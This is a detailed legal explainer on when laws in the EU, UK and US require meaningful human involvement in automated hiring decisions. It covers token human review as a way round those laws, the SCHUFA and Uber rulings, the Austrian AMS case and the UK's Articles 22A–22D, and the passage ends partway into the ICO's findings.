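# Legal requirements for human involvement in automated hiring decisions, and their loopholes

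## Where can a person take part in an automated hiring decision?

Automated hiring is the use of software to reject, score, rank, sort or recommend job applicants. These tools range from a fixed rule that rejects anyone without a work permit to a machine-learning model that estimates how well an applicant would suit the job. In Europe and the United States, many of the laws about these tools depend on what a person does in the process. Some apply only if no person really decides. Others require the employer to have people supervise the tool, or give rejected applicants the right to have a person review the decision.

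All of these rules are based on the assumption that a person can correct the software's mistakes. How far a person can do so depends on the stage at which they take part and what they see at that stage. An employer can appoint a reviewer who approves whatever the tool recommends, without assessing the case or being able to change the result. This nominal review may free the employer from legal obligations even though the software still makes the decisions.

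### The stages of screening

*Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2019) divides hiring into sourcing, screening, interviewing and selection, though the boundaries between these stages are not rigid. Sourcing builds a pool of candidates, and screening picks the ones to interview. Most of the argument about human involvement concerns screening, which has several steps.

It begins with the application form, where the applicant uploads a CV or answers questions, sometimes put by a chatbot. The form often contains knockout questions, whose wrong answer rejects the applicant automatically under a fixed rule. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), met them under the name "kill questions" when it studied employers' practices. As the ICO's *Key findings* describe them, they come at the start, allow only "yes" or "no", and concern matters such as the right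 to work in the UK or a required qualification. The output is a pass or a fail. (The ICO does not regard that outcome as a "decision" at all.)

A keyword filter searches the CV for particular words, job titles or qualifications. It can output a pass or a fail, but many filters produce a match score. *Better Together* (2025), an experimental study of AI-assisted recruitment, describes a hiring process in which recruiters saw a keyword-based "Resume Score" next to each candidate's application. They had no fixed rule for using the score.

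Between August 2023 and May 2024, the ICO audited companies that build scoring and ranking models. Its report, *AI tools in recruitment* (2024), lists what the products did. Some scored skills from CVs, written applications or interview answers. Others assessed candidates through behavioural games and psychometric tests, or predicted personality type from the language and tone of a video interview. One kind predicted how likely a candidate was to succeed in the recruiter's selection process, rather than in the job. The recruiter usually receives the result as a number, a colour band or an ordered list.

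The shortlist comes from that list, followed by the interview and the offer. People still mostly carry out these last steps, although software is now used in them too. In the experiments in *Better Together*, an AI system interviewed candidates before the recruiter's review, and the recruiter could read a report on the interview when choosing whom to shortlist. A hiring manager, usually an expert from the team with the vacancy, then interviewed the shortlisted candidates and passed or failed them.

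A person can take part at any of these points, and also before and after them. Someone writes the knockout question and sets the weight the model gives to traits such as adaptability. That work shapes every result, but because it happens before anyone applies, the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* does not accept design and configuration alone as human involvement in a decision about a particular candidate.

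### A thousand applicants

Suppose 1,000 people apply for one job. A knockout question eliminates 300 of them. A model scores the other 700 and ranks them. A recruiter opens the top 50 files and interviews 10 people, and a hiring manager offers the job to one of the 10. Apart from the knockout question, the figures follow an illustration in *UK regulator calls bullshit on claim by employers that they review applications* (2026), a blog post by the job board College Recruiter.

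Hunt writes in *Breaking the Applicant Funnel* that companies quite often get more than 1,000 applicants for one opening, now that AI tools let candidates apply with little effort. The ICO gives the example of a graduate and apprentice scheme with around 10,000 applications for 100 places.

The recruiter picked 10 applicants and the manager picked one of them, so the employer can truthfully say that a person made the final choice. But nobody looked at the 300 applications that the knockout question removed or the 650 that the model ranked below fiftieth, so people assessed only 50 of the 1,000 applicants, or 5 per cent.

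An employer's claim that a person made the hiring decision and a rejected applicant's complaint that no person decided to reject them can both be accurate, because they count decisions differently. When one of 1,000 applicants is hired, the employer counts a single decision about whom to hire, which a person made. The applicant counts each of the 999 rejections as a separate decision, and for most of them it is hard to name anyone who made it. The ICO also looks for human involvement in each decision about each candidate, at each stage of the process.

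The model in this example only ranked the applicants, and the recruiter stopped reading at 50. Other systems apply a cut-off. The ICO's *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026) describes applications that score below a set threshold and fail before a recruiter can review them. No recruiter reads the application in 600th place under either arrangement, but with a ranking, the vendor (the company that builds or sells the tool) can describe the tool as support for a human decision. The ICO noted in its audit that many vendors had not designed or marketed their suitability scores to make decisions. When it later spoke to employers, it found signs that some were using the scores that way.

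The recruiter stops at 50 largely because time is limited. *The Initial Screening Order Problem* (Alvarez, Mastropietro and Ruggieri, 2023) drew on work with the human resources staff of a large European company, who aimed to spend one minute on each candidate. At that pace, the top 50 files take 50 minutes and all 700 take 11 hours and 40 minutes. Some of the company's recruiters searched the whole pool. Others searched only part of it, and the aim was to find candidates who met a set of minimum requirements, not to rank them exactly.

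Alvarez and colleagues then simulated a screener with both habits, tiring over time and stopping at the first candidates who are good enough. This screener treated similar people differently depending on their place in the list. Because the simulations are based on one company's practices, they show how the effect can arise, not how often it does. There is also reason for some caution about blaming the software, since the company's recruiters could sort candidates by last name, and a recruiter who stops early will miss people in an alphabetical list too. A scoring model changes who ends up at the bottom and what reason the employer can give for not reading that far.

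There is some direct evidence that people don't read low-scoring applications. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired*, published in March 2026, draws on voluntary conversations with more than 30 employers. They generally said that hiring managers had to review the scores and select candidates by hand, but the ICO frequently saw signs that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of lower-scoring candidates. The report also cites a survey by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37 per cent of 1,000 UK human resources and recruitment professionals reported automating rejections entirely.

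### Three legal uses of human involvement

Laws on automated hiring bring a person into this process for three different purposes.

First, a person's involvement can serve as a **scope test**, which determines whether a law applies to a given use of a hiring tool. Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that are based only on automated processing. The UK's version now defines these as decisions with "no meaningful human involvement". If a person really does decide, these special provisions don't apply, but the rest of data protection law still does. In the example, whether they apply depends on whether the recruiter had a real part in rejecting the 650 people whose files were never opened.

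Human involvement can also be a **duty**. The EU's AI Act requires people to monitor hiring tools that it classes as high-risk and to be able to override or stop them. An overseer does not have to read any particular application. They might check a sample from the bottom of the ranking, find qualified people there and have the employer suspend the model. Even this competent oversight could leave the outcome unchanged for the person in 600th place if their application was not in the sample.

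Finally, the law can offer human review as a **remedy**, requiring the employer to have a person reconsider a rejection if the applicant asks. This can help applicants whom general oversight may miss, but only if they know about the right and use it.

A single law may combine these uses. Under the GDPR and its UK counterpart, only people who have been subject to a solely automated decision have the right to human intervention. An employer that passes its process off as human therefore also removes the applicant's right to ask for a human. The ICO saw a milder form of this problem in the many employers that did not think they were making automated decisions. These employers did not tell candidates about the automated decisions or put the specific safeguards in place, though many did have ordinary procedures for contesting a recruitment decision.

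### Why a scope test rewards a person on paper

An employer can reduce its obligations by adding a person only under a scope test. Suppose the employer in the example would rather not explain its model to 650 rejected applicants or handle their objections. It could have a recruiter read all 700 files, but that would take more than 11 hours by the estimate above and lose much of the saving for which it bought the tool. Or it could have the recruiter select the bottom 650 names and click "reject", which takes seconds and leaves a record of a human decision for every one of them. If nobody examines how the recruiter reached those decisions, the employer gets the same exemption either way.

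When the law requires human involvement or offers it as a remedy, clicking to approve the tool's output does not exempt the decision from that law. If an overseer or reviewer merely confirms the output, that is evidence of a breach.

An employer's incentive to add a person in name only depends on what the law requires if it admits that the software decides. Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits solely automated decisions unless the decision is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it or the person has given explicit consent. UK law had the same rule until February 2026. The ICO's *Introduction* to its findings explains that UK employers may now make such decisions on almost any lawful basis if they apply safeguards and meet further conditions before using especially sensitive data such as health records. According to Technology's Legal Edge (2026), a legal blog, a genuine human role in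 every decision about every candidate is often impractical at high volumes, and many employers will probably accept the label "solely automated" instead. If that forecast is right, UK employers should be less tempted than EU employers to add a person in name only.

Evasion and error are also hard to tell apart. The ICO contacted 37 employers and concluded that 16 were likely to be making solely automated decisions, while most of those it spoke to thought that the provisions probably did not apply to them. It had chosen employers that seemed likely to use these tools, so the proportion is a poor guide to employers in general. The finding also does not show that anyone arranged a sham, because an employer may sincerely believe that a manager's click is a decision. Applicants lose the same protections whether the employer is evading the rules or misunderstanding them.

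There is still a reasonable case for scope tests, because a person who weighs every application properly already protects applicants, and the ICO accepts that human involvement can itself be a safeguard. But genuine review is hard to distinguish from token review, and legislators have tried two ways to deal with this. California defines the human role in detail, requiring the reviewer to know how to interpret the tool's output, analyse it together with other relevant information and have authority to change the decision. Colorado has largely abandoned the test. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) stresses that the new law can apply even if a person reviews every output, so long as the output plays more than a trivial part in the decision.

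### The laws and their status

Several of these laws are about to take effect. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI statute before it applied, and Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado's New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026) reported on 1 December that the state had adopted rules to implement the new law. Enforcement may start later. Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) describes a federal court order that keeps the state's attorney general from acting on violations until 14 days after a ruling on a challenge by the AI company xAI.

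Sources disagree about when California's rules on automated decisions start to apply. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) gives a start date of 1 January 2027, while Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner gives a compliance deadline of 1 April 2027. With either date, employers do not have to comply yet.

The EU's Platform Work Directive covers work that people get through apps and websites. Member states must pass laws to implement it by 2 December 2026, according to Mondaq. CMS's *From gig to guarantee*, an undated overview, found that Hungary had taken no steps to do so.

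| Jurisdiction and law | Use of human involvement | In force on 4 December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR, Article 22 | Scope test and remedy | Yes, since May 2018 |
| UK: UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | Scope test and remedy | Yes, since 5 February 2026 |
| EU: AI Act | Duty | Not yet for hiring tools |
| EU: Platform Work Directive | Duty and remedy | Varies by country; national laws were due by 2 December 2026 |
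| New York City: Local Law 144 | Scope test | Yes, since 2023 |
| Colorado: Senate Bill 26-189 | Remedy | No; due on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois: Human Rights Act amendment and Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act | Scope test, for one reporting duty in the video interview law | Yes |
| California: privacy regulations on automated decisions | Scope test and remedy, with an exception for some hiring tools | No; compliance due in 2027 |

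## When is a hiring decision "solely" automated under the GDPR?

Article 22 of the GDPR, the oldest of these scope tests, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. The EU's 1995 data protection directive already used the word "solely".

Article 22 doesn't apply if the recruiter's bulk click on "reject" makes the 650 rejections human decisions. Otherwise, EU law prohibits them unless an exception applies. The maximum fine for breaching the article is €20 million or 4 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

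Although Article 22 uses the word "right", the EU's data protection authorities and its Court of Justice both treat it as a prohibition that applies whether or not an applicant invokes it. This matters in hiring because few applicants know that software rejected them.

### The conditions in Article 22

Three conditions must hold together: there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and its effects are serious enough.

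In hiring, the seriousness of the effects is the easiest condition to establish. Rejecting applicants usually doesn't change their legal rights, so the decision must have "similarly significant" effects instead. Recital 71, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the GDPR's articles, gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application and "e-recruiting practices without any human intervention" as examples. Recitals aren't binding by themselves, but courts use them to interpret the articles. The data protection authorities also treat denying someone an employment opportunity as a similarly significant effect.

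"Automated processing" is also broad. It includes profiling, which the GDPR defines as using personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, with performance at work as the first example. A model that scores CVs for suitability clearly fits. But the article is not limited to profiling or machine learning, so a product that uses a simple formula can also meet this condition.

The GDPR does not define "decision", beyond stating in Recital 71 that a decision may include a "measure". An employer could argue that the only decision in a recruitment exercise is the choice of whom to hire, and that everything before it is preparation. On that view, a ranking is not a decision, even about the applicant ranked 600th. In 2023, the Court of Justice considered a very similar argument from a credit agency.

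The remaining condition, "solely", is the one employers can most easily influence. Taken literally, the word would cover almost no decisions, since a person chose the software, switched it on and at some point pressed a button, while a reading generous to applicants could cover any decision that software influenced more than people did. Authorities and courts have adopted interpretations between these two, though not all the same one.

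### When the GDPR allows full automation

An employer that admits its process is solely automated needs one of the exceptions in Article 22(2): contractual necessity, legal authorisation or explicit consent. Private employers can rarely rely on legal authorisation, because it requires a law that permits the decision and includes safeguards for the people affected.

The contract exception looks more promising, since hiring ends in an employment contract, but it applies only if the automated decision is "necessary". In guidelines completed in February 2018 (WP251), the Article 29 Working Party, a group of data protection authorities, took the position that automation is not necessary if the employer has another effective method that intrudes less on privacy. The European Data Protection Board replaced the Working Party that May and endorsed the guidelines. The obvious alternative to a scoring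 model is to have a person read the applications.

Yet the same guidelines use recruitment as an example of when the exception may apply. In their example, a popular employer receives tens of thousands of applications and finds it can't practically identify suitable candidates without first using fully automated means to remove irrelevant applications. Automation may then be necessary to draw up a shortlist.

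An employer of ordinary size has a weak claim to the exception. At one minute per application, the pace that Alvarez and colleagues found at a large company, one recruiter would need more than eight 40-hour weeks to review 20,000 applications. The 700 applications that reach the model in the 1,000-applicant example would take less than 12 hours, or about 58 hours at five minutes each. That is a lot of work for one vacancy, but it is hard to call it impossible. The guidelines' example also concerns "irrelevant" applications, whereas the model in the 1,000-applicant example rejects people who passed the knockout question and may be well qualified. The claim is strongest for employers that receive the most applications, but they also reject the most people by machine.

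Under the GDPR, consent counts only if the person gives it freely, and recital 43 warns against relying on it where there is a clear imbalance between the parties. The authorities' guidance on consent treats employees' consent as problematic in most cases because they may fear the consequences of refusing. Job applicants are in a similar position and may have less bargaining power than employees. If applicants must tick a box marked "I agree to automated assessment" and have no other way to apply, they can refuse only by not applying.

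An employer could offer a real alternative by having a person read the applications of everyone who declines. Applicants would have to believe that declining would not harm their chances, and the employer would need enough recruiters to read these applications. If many people declined, the employer would lose much of the saving it bought the tool for.

If an employer relies on the contract exception or on consent, Article 22(3) requires safeguards, including at least the applicant's right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Recital 71 adds an explanation of the decision, which the Court of Justice addressed in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). Under WP251, the person who intervenes needs the authority and ability to change the decision, and should thoroughly assess all the relevant data, including anything new from the applicant.

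This review comes after the rejection. The GDPR normally gives an organisation a month to respond to such a request, or up to three months in complex cases. By then the employer may have filled the post, so a reviewer who concludes that the model was wrong about the person in 600th place may have no job left to offer them.

Article 22(4) allows an automated decision to be based on sensitive data, such as health, ethnicity or religious belief, only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest laid down in law, and with suitable safeguards. CVs often contain such data, since an applicant may explain a gap in employment by an illness or list voluntary work for a church. An employer that relies on the contract exception therefore also has to keep the model from using this information.

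### The regulators' test for human involvement

Under the WP251 guidelines, an employer cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating" human involvement. Oversight must be meaningful, "rather than just a token gesture", and the person who carries it out must have the authority and competence to change the decision. That person should also consider all the relevant data.

In the guidelines' examples, a decision is not solely automated when a person reviews the software's recommendation and takes other factors into account before deciding. It is still solely automated when someone routinely applies automatically generated profiles to people without any actual influence on the result.

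Clicking "reject" on 650 names at once is plainly the second kind. The recruiter may have full authority to take someone off the list and may be an excellent judge of CVs, but they considered no data about the 650 candidates except their position on the list.

A recruiter might never click anything and simply stop reading after the 50th of 700 ranked files. On the regulators' test, there is a good case that the 650 rejections of applicants whose files go unread are solely automated, and that the 40 rejections of people whose files the recruiter reads are not. The employer can say that the ranking rejects nobody and that a person chooses where to stop. But that person chooses only how many files to read, and the choice applies equally to all 700 applicants. Only the model's score separates the applicant in 40th place, whose file the recruiter opens, from the one in 600th.

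The test is much harder to apply to a recruiter who opens every file. WP251 sets no minimum time and no expected rate of disagreement with the software. Suppose the recruiter spends a minute on each of the 700 applications with the score on the screen, and departs from the model's recommendation in 14 cases, or 2 per cent. The recruiter could have reached that rate by rightly agreeing with a good model, or by glancing at the score and looking for reasons to confirm it.

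An inspector would need other evidence, such as how long each file stayed open, what the recruiter could see, and what happened when the model made an obvious mistake. The impact assessment that the GDPR requires for high-risk uses of personal data can help a little, because under WP251 organisations should record in it the degree of human involvement and the stage at which it takes place. If an employer has written "recruiter reviews all applications", a regulator can compare that claim with the system's logs.

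Although guidelines do not bind courts, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similarly practical approach on 4 April 2023, in cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had closed several drivers' accounts after its systems detected signs of fraud. It argued that a specialist team had examined the cases and made the decisions. The Amsterdam District Court had accepted this in 2021 and found that Article 22 did not apply.

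The Court of Appeal disagreed. It regarded the staff's limited part in the decisions as little more than symbolic. Uber could point to employees and a procedure, which is more than the employer with the bulk "reject" button has, but it still lost because it could not show that those employees had a real influence on the outcome. Employers who keep only a record that somebody approved each rejection could lose for the same reason.

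The same court ordered Ola to provide information about its use of fraud probability scores and earnings profiles in automated decisions about drivers' work. Such scores can affect what work a driver receives, although they do not dismiss the driver. These rulings do not bind courts in other countries. They concern people who were already working, not applicants, but the reasoning about symbolic involvement does not depend on that difference.

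### SCHUFA: when a score is itself a decision

Both WP251 and the Uber judgment concern the person at the end of the process. In *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21), a credit-scoring case decided in December 2023, the Court of Justice shifted the inquiry to an earlier stage.

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that statistically estimates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to banks and other businesses. A lender refused someone a loan after receiving unfavourable information from SCHUFA. The person asked SCHUFA to give them access to their data and delete entries they believed were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

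The data protection authority of the German state of Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA. The applicant challenged the refusal in the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether producing the score could itself be an automated decision under Article 22.

The Court read "decision" in the article broadly, relying partly on the reference to a "measure" in recital 71, and concluded that the term could include the result of a calculation about someone's ability to pay. The calculation was profiling and therefore automated. The Wiesbaden court had found that the bank almost always refused the loan when the score was too low, so the score significantly affected the person even though the bank sent the refusal.

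The Court then reasoned that accepting SCHUFA's argument would leave a gap in protection and invite companies to circumvent Article 22 by splitting the work between them. The score would count only as preparation, and the bank's refusal would be the only decision, so people could not use the rights that attach to automated decisions against the agency. They might have those rights against the bank, but the bank generally would not know how the agency had calculated the score.

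The Court therefore held that producing the score is itself an automated individual decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter, carry out or end a contract with the person.

The SCHUFA ruling weakens the defence that a human makes the final decision. SCHUFA's score could fall under Article 22 even though the bank still made its own decision. The Court asked how much the bank relied on the score, not whether the bank's employee had authority, competence and time.

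### Applying SCHUFA to a candidate score

A vendor that scores job applicants looks a lot like SCHUFA. Both calculate a number from personal data and give it to a customer, which decides whether to pursue a contract. Vendors also describe their scores as support for human decisions, which is close to SCHUFA's argument.

In the 1,000-applicant example, the employer relied on the score even more than the banks relied on credit scores. None of the 650 people ranked below fiftieth had any chance of an interview, whatever their CVs contained. The recruiter read the applications of the top 50 and rejected 40 of them for reasons other than the score. Credit scores can work the same way, since a low score can end an application even though a high one doesn't guarantee approval. The recruiter's careful review of the top 50 does not reduce the employer's reliance on the score for everyone else.

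If the vendor's score is a decision, the vendor needs an exception under Article 22(2) and must provide safeguards. Whether it is a decision depends on how the customer uses it. The same score would be an automated decision at an employer that uses it as a strict cut-off, but not at one that reads every application and looks at the score last. A vendor could have its customers promise by contract not to rely strongly on the score, but that promise would carry no more weight than a recruiter's token click if the customers' records showed that they did.

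In SCHUFA, a score passed from one "controller" to another. A controller is an organisation that determines why and how personal data is processed. Many hiring vendors present themselves as "processors", which handle data on an employer's instructions. Under the GDPR's definitions, a controller is not a third party in relation to its own processor. If a vendor really is only a processor, the employer has legally produced the score itself, so the exact situation in SCHUFA does not arise.

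That does not necessarily help the employer, which is then responsible for the whole sequence from scoring to rejection. A regulator can ask it directly whether a person had any influence on the rejection. The gap that concerned the Court is also smaller, because the applicant can demand answers from the organisation that controls the scoring. But the employer could argue that the Court widened the meaning of "decision" only to close that gap, so a score that stays within one organisation is still only preparation for a decision.

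The Court also left the meaning of "strongly" open. A finding that low scores led to refusal in almost all cases was enough, but the Court did not say whether 90 or 70 per cent would be. A percentage would not settle the matter either, because the recruiter in the earlier example, who reads all 700 files and agrees with the model 98 per cent of the time, may have reached each conclusion independently, without drawing on the score. An employer could test this by having recruiters assess a sample of applications without seeing the scores and comparing the results. Neither WP251 nor the judgment requires such a test, but it would give the employer far better evidence than a list of approvals.

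SCHUFA and WP251 can therefore lead to different results. A reviewer might have the authority and training that the regulators want and still follow the score nearly every time. The employer would then have a fair argument under the regulators' test that a human decided, but under the Court's test the score could already be the decision. The judgment carries more weight because the EU's highest court was interpreting the GDPR. Employers would be unwise to rely on a reviewer's job title when the outcomes almost always match the score.

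### The Austrian job centre's algorithm

A dispute in Austria concerns a score that stays within one organisation. The country's public employment service, the AMS, developed a system to estimate jobseekers' chances of finding work and planned to introduce it nationwide in 2021. It used data such as age, sex, education and employment history to place people in groups with high, medium or low prospects. The AMS intended to concentrate its more expensive support, such as training, on the medium group. An adviser would see the result, discuss it with the jobseeker and make the final classification.

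In August 2020 the Austrian data protection authority banned the system from the start of 2021 unless the AMS had a sufficient legal basis for it. The AMS appealed, and in December 2020 the Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban. The court considered the decisions not solely automated, giving weight to the adviser's final say and to the instructions and training meant to stop advisers from adopting the result without question.

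The data protection authority took the case to Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, which set aside the lower court's ruling on 21 December 2023, two weeks after SCHUFA, and sent the case back for a new decision. The adviser's final say was no longer enough to rule out Article 22. The lower court first had to examine whether the calculated prospects strongly guided the adviser's decision.

The Supreme Administrative Court applied the reasoning in SCHUFA even though the AMS both produced and used the score, with no separate company receiving it. An Austrian judgment doesn't settle the point for the rest of the EU, but it gives applicants a strong precedent against an employer that claims its in-house ranking is only preparation. The judgment also shows that telling staff to think independently proves little. The AMS had told its advisers not to follow the algorithm blindly, but whether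 they would have followed it anyway is a question of fact that can't be settled by training materials.

### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the article as part of the Digital Omnibus, which it presented as a simplification of EU digital law. The proposal would replace the first two paragraphs and leave the safeguards in the third unchanged. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) reproduces the Commission's wording. The article would allow solely automated decisions "only where" one of the three existing exceptions applies, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them.

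The larger change is to the contract exception. Under the new wording and an accompanying recital, an employer would no longer be barred from treating automation as necessary just because a person could have made the decision. If several automated methods were equally effective, the employer should use the least intrusive.

For hiring, the proposal could remove most of the difficulty with "necessary". Under WP251, the employer with 700 applications has to explain why nobody could spend 12 or 58 hours reading them. Under the proposal, that explanation would no longer be important. Employers always have to decide whom to hire before entering an employment contract, so almost any employer could try to use the exception. They would still have to consider less intrusive methods, but only automated ones.

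The Commission argues that the change would increase legal certainty. The present rule is hard to apply because an employer can't know in advance how many applications make automation necessary. The change might also encourage openness, which is an argument for the UK's looser rule too. If the law allowed full automation more readily, more employers might admit that software rejects applicants and give those applicants the right to contest the result. An applicant with a real right of review could be better off than one whose rejection a recruiter approved in a second.

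European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights organisations, opposes the rewrite. EDRi's *Beyond Simplification* argues that the article would change from a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions, and that automated decisions would come to seem normal. This objection is not decisive on its own, because "only where" would still forbid everything outside the three exceptions. But the change of tone could influence how courts interpret doubtful cases.

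EDRi's argument about necessity is stronger. A company can design a service around automation and then cite that design as proof that automation is necessary, which makes the test circular. EDRi lists recruitment among the fields where organisations could plausibly claim that large-scale operations require automation, even where meaningful human involvement remained feasible. It somewhat overstates how strict the present rule is when it says automation must be indispensable, since the authorities' recruitment example is based on what is practical. But that example applies only to an exceptional number of applications, and the proposal contains no such limit.

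EDRi also doubts the remaining safeguard, because human intervention often comes late, from people with little information, time or power to alter the outcome. This is the best answer to the argument that the rewrite would make employers more candid. They would have less reason to fake a human decision before the rejection, but they could still fake the review after it, which the Commission's wording does not define. Applicants would gain from the change only if the people who heard their objections could change the result and regulators checked that they did.

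The proposal soon met resistance in the Council of the EU, where the member states' governments negotiate. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft*, the compromise text that the Council's Cypriot presidency circulated in February 2026 deleted both the change to Article 22 and its recital, which would leave the article as it is. Agence Europe's *Cyprus presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* describes a later text that brings back the recital on automated decisions. The recital now specifies that people have the right not to be subject to automated processing except under certain conditions, which is much closer to the existing article than to the Commission's version.

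The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that the member states had agreed their position on the package. As The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reported, negotiations with the European Parliament begin only once its members have agreed their own position, and the wording of Article 22 could change again in those talks. Until both institutions adopt a final text and it takes effect, employers must follow the article as it has applied since 2018, including the Court's interpretation in SCHUFA.

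## What counts as meaningful human involvement in UK law?

The UK kept the GDPR, including Article 22, as domestic law when it left the EU. Section 80 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced that article with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR. The Act became law on 19 June 2025, and the new articles took effect on 5 February 2026. The lawyer Erskine-Fox points out in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that these are not retroactive, so the old Article 22 still governs a rejection that software made in January 2026.

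### Articles 22A to 22D

The scope test in Article 22A classes a decision as solely automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in making it. The Act does not define "meaningful", but anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision "is reached by means of profiling".

A suitability score calculated from a CV is profiling, so this factor will come up in most disputes about hiring tools. The Act does not specify whether profiling counts for or against meaningful human involvement. The ICO's draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), treats it as a reason for caution, because profiling is often so complex that a human reviewer struggles to explain or challenge the outcome.

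Section 80 also suggests that human involvement is "meaningful" only if the person actually uses their opportunity to accept, reject or influence the decision. Parliament set a different test for the intelligence services, whose decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human being "an opportunity" to do those things. A recruiter with a bulk "reject" button has that opportunity, and so does one who stops reading after the 50th file. If an opportunity were enough for employers too, Parliament would have had little reason to use different words for them.

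Article 22B keeps a narrower prohibition. An employer may not make a significant, solely automated decision based even partly on sensitive data, such as health records, unless it meets one of two conditions:

- the decision rests entirely on data that the person has explicitly agreed to the employer using; or
- the decision is necessary for a contract, or the law requires or authorises it, and there is also a substantial public interest.

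For other data, an employer can now rely on its own legitimate interests, provided they outweigh the applicant's.

The word "partly" could matter in hiring because CVs often contain sensitive details. If a model reads a whole CV, the applicant can argue that the prohibition still applies. Employers probably can't rely on consent, since the ICO considers it unlikely to be an appropriate basis for using applicants' data in most recruitment. An employer that wants to automate rejections would be safer removing sensitive details before the model scores anyone.

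Article 22C sets out the safeguards for every significant decision that is solely automated. The employer must give the applicant information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The old article listed the last three safeguards, and Article 22C expressly adds the first. Under the ICO's draft guidance, *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), employers must explain the decision in the applicant's own case and can't simply repeat their privacy notice.

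That guidance also distinguishes "human involvement", which takes place before the decision and determines whether these articles apply, from "human intervention", the review that an applicant can request afterwards. The ICO expects much the same of the reviewer in both cases, including authority to change the result and training in the tool's limitations. An employer that chooses full automation therefore still needs competent reviewers, but only for applicants who request a review.

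Article 22D lets the government specify by regulations which cases do or do not count as having meaningful human involvement, subject to approval by both Houses of Parliament. The government can also add to the safeguards.

Breaching Article 22B or 22C can bring a fine of up to £17.5 million or 4 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. An employer whose staff review decisions only nominally is still making solely automated decisions, so it breaks the law if it does not provide the safeguards. The nominal review is not an offence in itself.

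### How the UK test differs from the EU's

The UK now allows most solely automated hiring decisions that the EU prohibits, provided that the employer has a lawful basis, offers the required safeguards and does not use sensitive data in the decision.

UK law is worded more strictly than EU law. The UK statute itself requires human involvement to be meaningful, while in the EU that requirement comes from regulators' guidelines and court rulings on the word "solely". A UK employer therefore cannot argue that a token human click takes a decision outside the rules. The new wording changes less in practice than it appears to, because the ICO regards it as a clarification of its existing guidance, which already ruled out token gestures and rubber-stamping.

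UK and EU law may differ more over careful reviewers who nearly always agree with the software. Under SCHUFA, strong reliance on a score can make the score itself the decision. The Court of Justice decided SCHUFA after the Brexit transition period ended, so UK courts may consider the judgment but do not have to follow it. Article 22A makes reliance on profiling only one factor in whether human involvement is meaningful. A UK court could weigh that reliance against a recruiter's authority, training and time. It could then accept that the recruiter who reads all 700 files and departs from the model in 14 cases made the decisions, which an EU court would find harder to accept.

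### The arguments for and against the change

According to Business News Wales' *ICO Report Highlights Safeguards for Automated Decision-Making in Hiring Process* (2026), the government wanted to make it easier for firms to innovate responsibly with personal information, including by making decisions without human involvement. An employer that could not use the old exceptions can now automate openly and focus on explaining and correcting the results.

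There is some public support for this. In research that the ICO commissioned, people accepted that automated decisions could be fairer and more consistent, and were generally comfortable with software filtering CVs. They were warier of tools that rely more on profiling, such as online behavioural assessments, and worried that automation could introduce new biases.

Critics told Parliament that the bill removed people's right not to have computers make significant decisions about them, except where sensitive data was involved. They also said it missed an opportunity to strengthen the safeguards, and objected that ministers could redefine central concepts by regulations. The last objection has some force, because ministers could use Article 22D to rule out bulk approval, but could also use it to declare that approving a ranked list counts as meaningful involvement. Parliament can normally only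 accept or reject regulations, not amend them.

The new system also depends on employers being able to explain their tools. Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?*, published in July 2026, reports tests of two AI recruitment platforms. The same algorithm gave identical CVs different scores on different attempts, and it was largely unclear how the platforms scored CVs. Generic AI-written CVs outscored human-written ones despite missing obvious information. Two platforms are too few to judge the market, but an employer using either would struggle to give a rejected applicant the explanation that Article 22C requires.

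Applicants also need a regulator that acts when employers ignore their requests. Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (2026) reports that critics have accused the ICO of "ignoring" thousands of data protection complaints and threatened it with legal action. If the critics are right, the safeguards may do little for an applicant whose employer does not reply.

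The critics are more persuasive about these weaknesses than about the loss of the prohibition, which had not stopped UK employers from automating rejections. The ICO gathered its evidence on employers between March 2025 and January 2026, while the old Article 22 still applied, and found that many were probably making solely automated decisions anyway. Its findings cannot show whether the new law has made employers more open about automation, because that law was not yet in force.

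### What the ICO found

After its 2024 audit of vendors, the ICO searched the web and the customer case studies on more than 10 vendors' websites for employers likely to be using these tools. It checked privacy notices and careers pages for signs of automated decisions, and chose a mix of sectors, tools and recruitment stages.

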